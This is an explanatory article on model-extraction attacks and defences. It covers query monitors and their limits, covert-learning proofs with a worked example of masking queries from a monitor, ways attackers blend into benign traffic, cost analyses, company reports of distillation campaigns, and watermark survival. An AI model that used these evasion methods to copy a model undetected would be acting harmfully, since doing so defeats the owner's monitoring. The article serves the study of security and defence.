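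Linking the accounts would restore the full 10,000 queries and make detection almost certain, so evidence about who controls an account is at least as valuable as a better statistical test. Atli and colleagues doubt that monitoring by account history would catch a widely distributed Sybil attack. They consider authentication, rate limits and large upfront charges, but expect these to slow extraction without preventing it, and to inconvenience honest customers.

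On Caltech-256, Baseline flagged 87% of attack pictures and 44% of honest ones, so the total variation distance between single pictures was at least about 0.43. In 50 pictures from one account, an attacker would collect 43 or 44 flags on average and a customer 22. If the errors are independent, an alarm set at more than 33 flags would misclassify fewer than one in 500 attack batches and fewer than one in 500 honest ones. Detectors that check pictures one at a time therefore failed on Caltech-256, but an owner who combined the evidence from each account could probably have done much better. An attacker who sends many queries can stay undetectable only if their data matches the customers' data far more closely than ImageNet matches Caltech-256.

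### Matching the customers

The bound also implies that the attacker has to match benign traffic rather than the victim's training data. Experiments that use the victim's test images as honest queries, as many do, treat these two distributions as the same. Mei and colleagues call this setting "overly idealized" because users typically have no access to data from the distribution on which the owner trained the model. An attacker whose images match the training data almost perfectly may therefore still send queries that differ noticeably from those of customers.

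A detector that measures distance from the training data cannot exploit this difference. Mei and colleagues, whose detector works this way, think the detection problem is solvable only if honest queries are closer to the training data than malicious ones are.

However, an owner with a record of benign traffic can also compare the number, timing and mix of species of a user's queries with that record. A birdwatcher might send 30 pictures over a weekend, mostly of common local species, while an attacker might send tens of thousands at a steady rate, day and night, covering all 200 species.

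The attacker has good reason to seek such wide coverage. When Atli and colleagues copied a classifier of animals and vehicles using ImageNet pictures, the surrogate recognised 79% of horses, while the victim recognised 96%. For deer, the figures were 84% and 95%. The victim had assigned few of the attacker's pictures to either class, so the surrogate had few examples of them to learn from. Atli and colleagues suggest that a realistic attacker might correct this by adding pictures of underrepresented classes.

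Detection also depends on what an account's queries are compared with. A simpler version of Mei and colleagues' detector, which compared all of an account's pictures with the whole training set at once, performed poorly when customers used only a few classes. An account that covers every class, however, may look unusual when compared with benign traffic.

An attacker can imitate customers in these respects too, by slowing down, accepting uneven coverage or choosing poor photographs. This makes the attack take longer or the answers less useful. The attacker also has to know what benign traffic looks like, which public data doesn't show.

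Legitimate customers also differ from one another, which makes attackers harder to detect. Schnell makes a similar point about writing. A schoolchild, a novelist and a mathematician do not draw from one distribution of human text, so a general detector has to work for many kinds of writer. A museum cataloguing its photo archive might send a bird classifier 50,000 sharp pictures of every species in a single week, and an attacker only needs to resemble that museum, not the average customer. If the service wants to keep such customers, volume and coverage can justify asking who they are, but are poor grounds for blocking them automatically.

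### Hiding from monitors with limited computing power

The total variation bound applies even to a detector with unlimited computing power. Real monitors have limited computing power, so in theory attackers can also evade them with queries that differ statistically from innocent ones, as long as no efficient algorithm can detect the difference.

Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, study a learner who chooses inputs to an unknown function while an eavesdropper watches all the inputs and outputs. Their motivating example is a biologist who has to run experiments in a lab where anyone can see them. In model extraction, the learner is the attacker and the eavesdropper is the owner's query monitor. A covert learning algorithm has to satisfy two conditions:

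- With high probability, the learner obtains a model nearly as accurate as the best one in a chosen class, such as decision trees.
- A program that has only random inputs and their outputs can produce fake records of the whole exchange, and no efficient observer can distinguish the fakes from the real ones.

Under the second condition, an observer who watches the exchange learns no more than they would from a batch of random examples. They can't even tell which class of models the learner had in mind.

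The method relies on a problem called Learning Parity with Noise (LPN). A parity function selects certain bits of its input and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Given enough random inputs with correct outputs, anyone can find the selected bits by solving linear equations. But if some of the outputs, chosen at random, are wrong, nobody knows an efficient way to find them, and cryptographers widely assume that none exists.

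Suppose the victim computes the parity of the first and third bits of a four-bit input. The attacker wants the output for 1000 but needs to hide the query, because sending 1000 directly would look suspicious.

1. The attacker sends two random inputs, 0110 and 1101. The victim answers 1 to both.
2. The attacker adds the two inputs bit by bit without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The result, 1011, is the mask.
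3. The attacker adds the mask to 1000 in the same way and sends the result, 0011. The victim answers 1.
4. Parities add up in the same way as their inputs. The attacker therefore adds the three answers without carrying, 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, and this is the output for 1000.

The monitor has received 0110, 1101 and 0011, but not 1000. In an example this small, it could try every combination. In the full method, the attacker requests one random input for each bit in an input, secretly chooses which ones to combine into each mask, and randomly flips a few of the mask's bits. Distinguishing the masked queries from random inputs then requires solving a version of the LPN puzzle. The flipped bits also cause some errors in the decoded answers, which the learning algorithms can tolerate.

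Canetti and Karchmer prove that this works for noisy parity functions, assuming that LPN remains hard when few of the outputs are wrong. Under the stronger assumption that algorithms running in somewhat less than exponential time cannot solve standard LPN, they extend the result to decision trees whose size grows at most polynomially with input length. They also cover finding which parities of a few input bits correlate strongly with a function. If the victim is not a decision tree, the attacker still obtains an approximation nearly as good as the best such tree can provide.

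In another version, the observer can falsify the answers, as some of the defences described earlier do. The learner then either obtains a good model or, with high probability, notices the tampering and stops. To notice the tampering, it needs some genuine examples to check against.

Karchmer developed these ideas into a theorem about monitors in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). An observational defence, roughly, tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. It is *complete* if benign clients can use the model freely, and *sound* if it catches malicious clients and prevents them from copying the model. If the stronger LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defence that satisfies a basic form of completeness can also be sound for a model whose behaviour a polynomial-size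 decision tree can reproduce. The attacks in the proof require no knowledge of how the defence works and do not adapt to its reactions.

Karchmer also finds that a complete and sound defence would provably protect models that are hard to learn from random examples, since the attacker could no longer benefit from specially chosen queries. It would not help the owner of a typical image classifier, because such a model can be learned from ordinary labelled examples, and the owner trained it that way. An attacker with enough in-distribution pictures does not need cryptography to disguise the queries.

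These proofs do not show that attackers can hide from the monitor of a real image or text service. The masked queries imitate uniformly random bits, and a picture of random pixels would stand out among bird photographs, so the owner could block it without affecting any customer. Karchmer extends the method to inputs whose features vary independently of one another, but only for models that depend on very few of those features. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph and neighbouring words in a sentence are far from independent.

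The results also describe how difficulty grows with input length, but they don't give a number of queries for a particular service. They cover only what a monitor can learn from queries, not other evidence, such as a payment card shared by 50 accounts. Still, they give good reason to doubt that anyone will find a general proof of security for query monitors. Without one, an owner has to rely on tests against known attacks, and a monitor that passes them may still miss a new one.

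### Is there anything left to steal?

Mei and colleagues assume that malicious users have little or no data from the victim's domain, because model stealing "becomes unnecessary" for anyone who has enough of it. If this is right, attackers with plenty of in-distribution data, who are the hardest to detect, also have the least to gain from stealing the model.

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tested how much an attacker gains from the victim and how much from the data. Their baseline attacker has a random part of the victim's own training set, queries the victim with only those examples and trains a surrogate on the answers. They tested this attack on CIFAR-10 images and on MNLI, a language task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows the surrogates' accuracy.

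| Share of the victim's training data | CIFAR-10 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| 50% | 92.1% | 81.9% |
| Victim itself | 95.5% | 83.6% |

Shafran and colleagues then replaced the victim's answers with the true labels. The surrogates performed almost equally well whether they learned from the victim's full probabilities, its top label alone or the true labels. With 30% of the data, they also learned at a similar speed from all three. The researchers conclude that the victim only provides labels to an attacker with good data, who may be able to get them more cheaply elsewhere.

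Unrelated queries mainly helped attackers who had little in-distribution data. For an attacker with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, adding queries from other sources improved the surrogate's performance by up to 50%, but with half of the data the improvement was at most 1.4%. Shafran and colleagues then altered the victim to return plausible but false answers whenever its confidence in a query was low. The benefit of unrelated queries shrank or disappeared, and some surrogates did worse than those trained on in-distribution data alone. The defence worked less well against some of the text queries, because they resembled the victim's own data. Shafran and colleagues see no way to stop an attacker who can sample precisely from the victim's domain without also spoiling the answers for customers.

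Mei and colleagues' results suggest that "enough" data is quite a lot. In the CIFAR-10 test described earlier, a surrogate trained on the victim's answers to 5,000 genuine pictures reached 70.8%. Adding unrelated pictures raised this to 89.3% when the victim had no defence. A human labeller could not have given the same help, since an unrelated picture often has no correct label among the victim's classes. An attacker with a moderate amount of good data can therefore get more from the victim than labels for those pictures. A monitor that blocks unrelated queries removes this extra benefit, but the attacker can still learn from the genuine pictures.

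Shafran and colleagues also compare costs. An owner who needs $n$ examples pays $n(p_l + c_c)$, where $p_l$ is the price of a label and $c_c$ the cost of collecting an example. For an attacker, $n$ becomes the number of queries and $p_l$ the victim's price per answer. Extraction makes economic sense only if the attacker's total is lower. Labelling the 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at Amazon's price of $0.04 each costs $2,400, and the pictures are free on the internet. An attacker who relies on 20 million synthetic queries would have to pay less than $0.00012 per answer to save money. An attacker who sends only 3,000 real pictures could pay up to $0.80 per answer.

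The $0.80 figure is too favourable to the attacker, because it compares the cost of labelling a full dataset with that of a much weaker surrogate. Human labels for the same 3,000 pictures would cost $120. Shafran and colleagues found that true labels work about as well as the victim's answers, so querying the victim saves money only if each answer costs less than $0.04. Methods that also learn from unlabelled pictures reduce the labelling cost further. The attacker of Jagielski and colleagues, who had all the CIFAR-10 training images, reached 88.0% with 250 answers, and 250 human labels would cost $10. The objection is therefore convincing for pictures of cats and lorries.

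The claim that extraction is unnecessary for an attacker with in-distribution data holds only if that data is labelled. It is less convincing when labelling requires expertise, and Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that medical data is probably an exception. The retina collection in Atli and colleagues' experiments has about 85,000 training images. If a specialist charged $2 to grade each one, the labels would cost $170,000. An attacker might obtain the images without the grades, for example from a hospital archive or a public collection, and would then still have a reason to extract the model.

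The objection is weakest for language models that write full replies. Shafran and colleagues did test a language task, but each answer was one of three labels. When the output is a worked solution or a working program, the victim's answers are the valuable part, since anyone can cheaply download or write many programming questions. Suppose an expert charges $50 an hour and takes half an hour per question. Human answers to 100,000 questions would cost $2.5 million, while a victim charging two cents per reply would provide them for $2,000. These prices are invented, but the gap would remain large even if they were wrong by a factor of ten. The attacker would still have to choose useful questions and pay to train the surrogate.

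Ordinary questions also help hide the attacker. Customers ask a general-purpose language model about almost everything, so a public collection of questions can closely resemble benign traffic without any effort by the attacker. The owner may find little to detect in any single query, while the attacker can still gain a great deal from the answers.

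## How well does monitoring work on language-model traffic?

A single prompt rarely shows why somebody sent it, so *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that tests whether 1,500 prompts, taken together, differ from the service's past traffic. The detector did very well in the researchers' own tests, published in June 2026. In a benchmark published that October by a team that includes two of the same researchers, it missed every batch of attack traffic made up of ordinary prompts. The two results are compatible, and they probably differ mainly because the attackers' prompts came from different sources.

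### Comparing a window with past traffic

Liu and colleagues call the group of prompts a window. It can hold the prompts of one account, of several accounts, or of everyone who used the service in a short period. The detector needs a record of past benign traffic, the reference, and works as follows:

1. A sentence encoder, a small neural network, turns every prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Prompts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
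2. The owner draws two random batches of 1,500 prompts from the reference and measures the discrepancy between them. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much honest traffic varies by chance.
3. The owner sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of these 1,000 values. This takes no examples of attacks.
4. When a new window arrives, the detector measures its discrepancy from 20 random reference batches and takes the average. If the average exceeds the threshold, it raises an alarm.

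The discrepancy is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which VarDetect also uses for pictures. For a reference batch $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and a window $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the detector estimates its square as

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(r_i, r_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(t_i, t_j) - \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(r_i, t_j)$$

As before, the three terms are the average similarities within the reference, within the window, and between the two. The similarity $k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$ is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. Liu and colleagues average four versions with different values of $\sigma$ so that the result doesn't depend on a single choice of scale.

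Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 between two honest prompts, 0.70 between two of the attacker's, and 0.40 between one of each. A window that contains only attack prompts then has a squared discrepancy of $0.60 + 0.70 - 2 \times 0.40 = 0.50$. If 10% of the prompts in the window are the attacker's, the value drops to 0.005, and at 5% it is 0.00125. In general, an attacker's share of $\rho$ multiplies the squared discrepancy by $\rho^2$. Chance variation in the squared discrepancy is roughly inversely proportional to the window size, so detecting half the share takes about four times as many prompts.

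A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of honest windows. When Liu and colleagues compared each window with a single reference batch, the false positive rate was 5.3%. Averaging over 20 batches, which removes much of the random variation, reduced the rate to 0.3%.

### Results on 14 combinations of text

Liu and colleagues made 14 combinations of attack prompts from four published extraction methods and benign text from various sources. They also adapted several older detectors to text. The table shows the average share of windows that four of the detectors flagged, grouped by how much of the window came from the attacker.

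| Detector | Honest windows | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | All attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis score caught more of the windows with a 5% attacker share, but it also flagged one honest window in seven. The older detectors did even worse when Liu and colleagues kept the original procedures. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest streams and 49.0% of attack streams, so its alarms didn't help identify attacks. SEAT flagged 14.3% and 15.0%, respectively. Both look for traces of deliberately altered pictures, and language-model prompts don't usually contain anything equivalent.

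When the attacker's share is small, detection is much less likely with a smaller window. On five of the combinations, reducing the window from 1,500 prompts to 100 lowered detection from 74.4% to 1.2% at a 5% share, and from 93.6% to 4.8% at a 10% share. Windows in which at least half the prompts came from the attacker still triggered the alarm nearly every time. Lowering the alarm threshold to the 90th percentile raised detection at a 5% share to 83.6% on the same five combinations, but it also raised the false positive rate from 0% to 1.6%.

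The detector also depends on a reference free of attack prompts. If an extraction campaign has been running unnoticed for months, the owner's record of "benign" traffic will include the attacker's prompts. Liu and colleagues simulated this by adding attack prompts to the reference and recalculating the threshold.

| Attack prompts in the reference | Honest windows flagged | 5% attack windows flagged | 10% attack windows flagged |
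|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0% |

When attack prompts made up 5% of the reference set, the detector accepted windows with the same share of attack prompts and flagged most honest windows because they no longer matched the reference. It still flagged every window made up entirely of attack prompts. Liu and colleagues recommend starting from a trusted set of prompts and controlling what the owner adds to it. This is difficult for a service whose customers' interests change, since an old reference gradually stops resembling current benign traffic.

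### Where the attack prompts came from

In some of the 14 combinations behind the averages, the detector caught every window with a 5% attacker share, while in others it caught almost none.

| Attack prompts | Benign prompts | 5% attack windows flagged | 10% attack windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD questions inside an extraction template | SQuAD questions | 100% | 100% |
| Queries derived from Wikipedia text by the MeaeQ attack | IMDB film reviews | 100% | 100% |
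| Random words | BoolQ yes/no questions | 90.7% | 100% |
| Generated medical questions | Medical prompts from real chats | 46.7% | 100% |
| Wikipedia text | SQuAD questions | 4.0% | 60.7% |
| Wikipedia text | BoolQ yes/no questions | 4.0% | 51.3% |

In 12 of the 14 combinations, the attack prompts were based on Wikipedia, while the benign prompts came from datasets for particular tasks, such as judging film reviews. Encyclopaedia text is easy to tell apart from film reviews. The detector performed worst when the benign prompts were SQuAD or BoolQ questions, which people wrote about Wikipedia articles, so their subjects overlap with those of the attack prompts.

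Only one combination drew its attack prompts and benign prompts from the same source, SQuAD, a public collection of reading-comprehension questions. The attack, Model Leeching, wraps each question in a fixed set of instructions about how to answer, and this repeated wording probably explains why the detector caught it so easily. None of the tests covered an attacker who sends unaltered prompts from the same source as the customers'.

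Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to blend in. They took the MeaeQ attack on a classifier of film reviews and selected queries whose embeddings resembled the benign ones. When attack queries made up 5% of a window, one selection method reduced detection from 84% to 70%, and another reduced it to 78%. Windows with 10% or more attack queries still always triggered the alarm. Both methods also lowered the surrogate's accuracy, from 76.4% to about 67%, so hiding didn't help the attacker much in this test. But the attacker was choosing from Wikipedia-derived text, and even the best available queries still differed from the customers' queries. An attacker with real film reviews would have started with much closer matches.

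### The same test on ordinary chat prompts

The October benchmark, MEA-Bench, comes closer to this situation. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare six extraction attacks and ten defences under matched conditions. Three of the defences monitor queries. Three others place signals in the victim's replies, but these signals did not reliably reach the surrogate. The paper tests the query monitors against two attacks, each with a budget of 1,000 queries.

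The SeqKD attack takes its prompts from a fixed pool and trains the surrogate directly on the victim's replies. About 80% of the pool comes from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The rest comes from 11 public question sets on mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense. The QEDKS attack generates its own prompts. It starts with three seed questions, uses templates to produce 498 more, and then generates 499 follow-up questions based on the victim's replies.

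The detectors examined 50 prompts at a time. The table shows the share of batches they flagged.

| Detector | SeqKD (ordinary prompts) | QEDKS (templates and follow-ups) | Honest batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |

MMD and SEAT separated the two attacks completely. They recognised the style of QEDKS's questions but found almost nothing to recognise in SeqKD's prompts, even though both attacks had the same purpose and the same method of training on the victim's replies. MEA-Bench therefore supports the view that these detectors respond to how an attacker produces prompts, and that natural-looking prompts are much harder to identify.

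Batch size alone probably doesn't explain the result, although the June tests used windows 30 times as large. Every SeqKD batch consisted entirely of attack prompts, and in June the detector caught nearly all such windows with only 100 prompts. It also caught every QEDKS batch with 50. Larger windows might reveal a smaller difference between SeqKD's prompts and the benign ones, since a difference that is invisible in 50 queries can be obvious in 10,000, as the earlier example of flying birds showed. MEA-Bench did not test this, and its budget of 1,000 prompts per attack was too small to fill one full-size June window.

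There were also few batches. Each attack supplied 20, so SEAT's 5% is a single batch. MMD missed all 20, which is still strong evidence, if the batches are independent, that it would catch fewer than about 14% of them in the long run. The false positive rates are much less certain because they rest on only four honest batches. A detector that flagged half of all honest batches would have a 6% chance of flagging none of the four, so the 0% in the table does not rule out a false positive rate too high for any business to accept.

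The SeqKD result is also harder to interpret because the MEA-Bench paper gives no source for the 1,000 benign prompts used to set the thresholds and measure false positives. If they came from the same pool as the attack prompts, there was no difference to find, and the failure follows from the theoretical limit on all detectors. If they came from another collection of chats, MMD failed to distinguish the two collections in batches of 50. Either case could describe a real attacker who downloads other people's prompts, but only the second would be an experimental finding about the detector.

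The benchmark is also a poor measure of how much an undetected attacker gains. With one pair of models, the SeqKD surrogate averaged 61.1% on six tests and the QEDKS surrogate 59.1%. With another pair, the scores were 57.6% and 63.3%, so writing distinctive prompts had no consistent advantage. With the first pair, SeqKD's score stayed between 60.5% and 61.1% whether the attacker sent 100, 1,000 or 10,000 queries. The surrogate had started as a capable chatbot, and the victim's replies seem to have added little to its test scores. The campaigns companies have reported involved far more queries, often aimed at particular skills.

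### False alarms among a million accounts

Even with a false positive rate of 0.3%, most alarms can be false, because few customers are extractors. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to extractors. Each account sends one window of prompts, and the detector catches every extractor and flags 0.3% of everyone else. It raises 100 correct alarms and about 3,000 false ones. An owner who closed every flagged account would shut out about 30 legitimate customers for each extractor. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.01%.

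The 0.3% estimate is also less reliable than it looks. It comes from about 6 false alarms in 2,100 honest windows, many of which must share prompts. Fifty windows of 1,500 prompts each would require 75,000 prompts to avoid overlap, and most of the benign test pools were much smaller.

Liu and colleagues built each benign window from prompts drawn at random from the whole benign pool, so no window held a single customer's history. A radiologist who uses a general-purpose chatbot for work might send 1,500 prompts about scans, and these would differ from the service's overall traffic just as an extractor's prompts on a narrow topic would. The false positive rate for individual accounts is therefore likely to be far higher than 0.3%. The monitor would also repeatedly flag the same people, because the radiologist's next 1,500 prompts would be about scans too.

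The detector is better suited to windows that mix prompts from many accounts, because these resemble random samples of the service's traffic. But an alarm on a mixed window only shows that the traffic has changed. The owner still has to find out which accounts are responsible and whether the cause is an extraction campaign, a new group of customers or thousands of students revising for an exam.

A second kind of evidence can make the alarms more useful. Suppose that half of the extractors pay with a card that at least ten other accounts also use, and that the same is true of 1% of the honest accounts that the detector flagged. If the owner investigates only flagged accounts with such a card, 50 extractors and 30 honest customers remain. Most of the alarms are now correct, although half of the extractors have escaped. (These shares are invented.)

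The owner can also respond in a way that does little harm to customers. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, give every query a suspicion score:

$$s = 0.20 + 0.15\,L + 0.15\,f + \min\!\left(0.35,\; 0.7\,\frac{t+1}{B}\right)$$

Here $L$ is 1 if the query has at least eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and 0 otherwise, and $f$ measures the presence of words such as "define", "explain" and "which". The last term grows with the number of queries $t$ already sent in the session, relative to the attacker's total query budget $B$, which a model's owner would have to guess in practice. The system acts when the score exceeds 0.6. If $f$ is 1 and every query has at least eight tokens, this happens after the attacker has used about a seventh of the budget.

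Many students would meet these criteria too, so the score would be a poor reason to close an account. Dai and Dong instead add a true sentence about a useless topic, such as an obsolete medical theory, to the reply. An automated attacker that picks its next question from the previous answer may waste queries on that topic. In tests on medicine, finance and law, this reduced the surrogates' agreement with the victim by 6.2% on average, without reducing accuracy on the exam-style benchmark questions that represented legitimate users. The tests don't show how real customers would react to the extra sentences. An attacker can delay this defence by splitting the work into separate sessions, and one who works through a fixed list of prompts has no reason to ask about the added topic.

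### What the companies report

Companies that run large language models can use much more than the text of the prompts to detect extraction. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of extracting capabilities from its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Accused laboratory | Exchanges | Reported targets | Reported evidence of who was responsible |
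|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive requests | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

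Some of the signs Anthropic describes are in the prompts. The campaigns sent huge numbers of requests with very similar structures, aimed at a few skills valuable for training. In Anthropic's example, a prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts form a pattern. Some prompts attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training data for a reasoning model.

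Other signs concern the accounts. In the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic found synchronised traffic, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic also used internet addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This evidence doesn't depend on how natural the prompts look, so it could in principle expose an attacker who sends ordinary public questions. It also allowed Anthropic to name particular laboratories, since a repetitive prompt alone doesn't identify its sender.

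Linking accounts matters because each one may send relatively little traffic. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, less than half of one 1,500-prompt window. But the volume per account varied widely. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If there were fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, enough for a monitor to examine at least some of the accounts individually.

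Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the laboratories got around this through commercial proxy services, which resell access through networks of accounts. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction traffic with the requests of unrelated customers. Those customers pay the proxy service for the requests that serve as cover, whereas an attacker in the studies of image classifiers had to find and pay for ordinary queries. The June results suggest that a large enough window could still reveal extraction if it makes up at least 25% of an account's traffic and the prompts are distinctive. Detection is much less likely at 5%, and closing the account also cuts off everyone else who was using it.

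Anthropic says it detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic could therefore observe the campaign in progress, but the campaign collected more than 13 million exchanges by Anthropic's count.

The company says it has since built classifiers for extraction patterns, including requests for step-by-step reasoning, and tools to detect coordination across many accounts. It has also tightened identity checks for educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which it describes as the most common routes for fraud. It shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers.

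OpenAI had made a similar accusation eleven days earlier, in a memo to the US House committee on competition with China. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). A Reuters report in The News International quoted OpenAI as saying that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways to reach its models through third-party routers that masked the source, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation. The quoted evidence is about who used the models and how they gained access, not about unusual prompts.

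Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. One instruction told Gemini to keep its reasoning in the same language as the user's input. Google inferred from this and the range of questions that the attacker wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It said its systems detected the attack in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. According to Android Authority, Google also blocked the accounts involved. Unlike the other two companies, Google did not blame one country. TechBriefly (2026) reported that Google attributed most attempts to private firms or researchers seeking a competitive advantage, and that the attempts appeared to come from around the world.

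### How far to trust these accounts

None of the three accused laboratories had answered Anthropic's allegations when TechInformed reported on them, and DeepSeek and its parent company High-Flyer did not immediately reply to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. The only detailed accounts therefore come from Anthropic and OpenAI, though the laboratories' silence is not evidence that the accusations are true.

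Just Security, a law and policy publication, regards OpenAI's disclosure as corroborating the pattern that Anthropic described. In written testimony to the House committee in April, Yusuf Mahmood said that xAI had also accused Chinese firms of such attacks. Similar reports from several companies with separate records make it more likely that large extraction campaigns take place, but they do less to confirm the details. For example, OpenAI's memo supports the claims about DeepSeek, but not the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax. Anthropic published totals, descriptions and one approximate prompt, so outsiders cannot check how it decided which accounts belonged to which campaign.

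Some outsiders also question how the companies present the activity. Erik Cambria, a professor of artificial intelligence at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said the boundary between legitimate use and exploitation "is often blurry", according to TechInformed, citing CNBC. Distillation is standard practice, including at American laboratories. A customer who asks Claude to grade thousands of answers might be evaluating a product or training a rival model, and the requests could be identical. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, suggested that one reason for publishing the accusations at that time may have been to build a case against selling more chips to Chinese companies. Anthropic used its announcement to argue for export controls, which gives it an interest in how serious the problem appears, although that doesn't make its account false.

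Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not publish error rates for their detectors. Without a false positive rate, outsiders cannot estimate how many of the 24,000 accounts belonged to ordinary customers, some of whom may have bought access from a proxy service without knowing who else was using it. A true positive rate is harder to obtain because a company cannot count the campaigns it missed. The campaigns that companies have described involved repetitive prompts, coordinated accounts or both, but those may be the only kinds they can find. Someone who slowly sent prompts from public chat collections through unconnected accounts would not appear in these reports, even if such attackers were common.

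The companies could measure part of this without revealing how their detectors work. They could hire testers to run different kinds of extraction campaigns, including some with ordinary public prompts, and publish the share the monitoring team caught. They could also let an outside auditor examine a random sample of closed accounts and estimate how many belonged to honest customers.

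## Do watermarks in a classifier survive extraction?

An owner whose monitor missed an extraction may later find a suspicious model and want to know whether it is a copy. A watermark can help only if it passed from the victim model to the surrogate. The first classifier watermarks were designed for another kind of theft, and extraction erases most of them. Two later designs usually survive a straightforward extraction, but an attacker with many pictures can easily remove at least one of them.

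### Secret pictures with odd labels

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) addresses the risk that customers who buy a trained classifier, including its weights, will pass it on in breach of the licence. It proposes a trigger set of 100 abstract images, each labelled with a randomly chosen class, such as "automobile". The owner adds two of these images to every training batch. Large networks have enough spare capacity to memorise the odd labels while learning the real task.

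| Victim | Accuracy on test pictures | Triggers given the secret label |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unmarked | 93.4% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, marked | 93.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), unmarked | 74.0% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100, marked | 73.7% | 100% |

The watermark barely reduces accuracy, and unmarked models match the trigger labels about as often as guessing would. To prove that the trigger set is older than the dispute, the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to it beforehand, which keeps the set secret until the owner reveals it and prevents anyone from changing it later. In Adi and colleagues' tests, the watermark also survived four kinds of further training if the triggers had been included from the start.

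All of these tests began with the marked weights. An extractor never has them, and trains a new network on the answers to queries that don't include the triggers. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show what happens next with a model small enough to check by hand. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer 1 if they add up to more than 1. The owner's secret is that it also answers 1 when $x_2 = -1$, which no customer would send. The model computes a score and answers 1 if the score is positive:

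$$s = R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2 + 2) + 1$$

Here $R(z)$ is $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For ordinary inputs, the score simplifies to the intended $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. When $x_2 = -1$, the score equals $x_1$, so the model gives the secret answer.

An attacker who sends only ordinary inputs learns roughly $s' = 0.96\,R(x_1) + 1.08\,R(x_2) - 1$. This rule nearly matches the original on ordinary inputs, but at $x_2 = -1$ the score never rises above $-0.04$, so the surrogate outputs 0 and the watermark is lost, even though the attacker didn't try to remove it.

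Extraction also removed most of the watermark from real classifiers. Jia and colleagues gave several classifiers an ordinary watermark, then extracted each one by having it label its own training data. A digit classifier gave the secret label to nearly 100% of its triggers, but its surrogate did so for only 0.3%. Across six experiments, the surrogates gave the secret label to between 0.3% and 9% of triggers.

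### How many matches are enough?

To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the triggers and counts how often it gives the secret labels. Suppose there are 50 triggers and ten classes, and the suspect matches 25 times. An unrelated model that guesses correctly 10% of the time would average 5 matches. The probability that it reaches 25 or more is

$$P(X \ge 25) = \sum_{i=25}^{50} \binom{50}{i}\, 0.1^i \; 0.9^{50-i} \approx 1.0 \times 10^{-12}$$

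or about 1 in a trillion. The watermark therefore doesn't have to survive intact. Fifteen matches would still be a coincidence of about 1 in 13,500, although ten would turn up about once in 41 tries.

These odds assume that unrelated models match no more often than a guesser would, which the owner of the suspect model may well dispute. They also apply to a single test. If the watermark's owner tests the suspect model against a million different trigger sets, the probability that at least one reaches 25 matches by chance rises to about one in a million.

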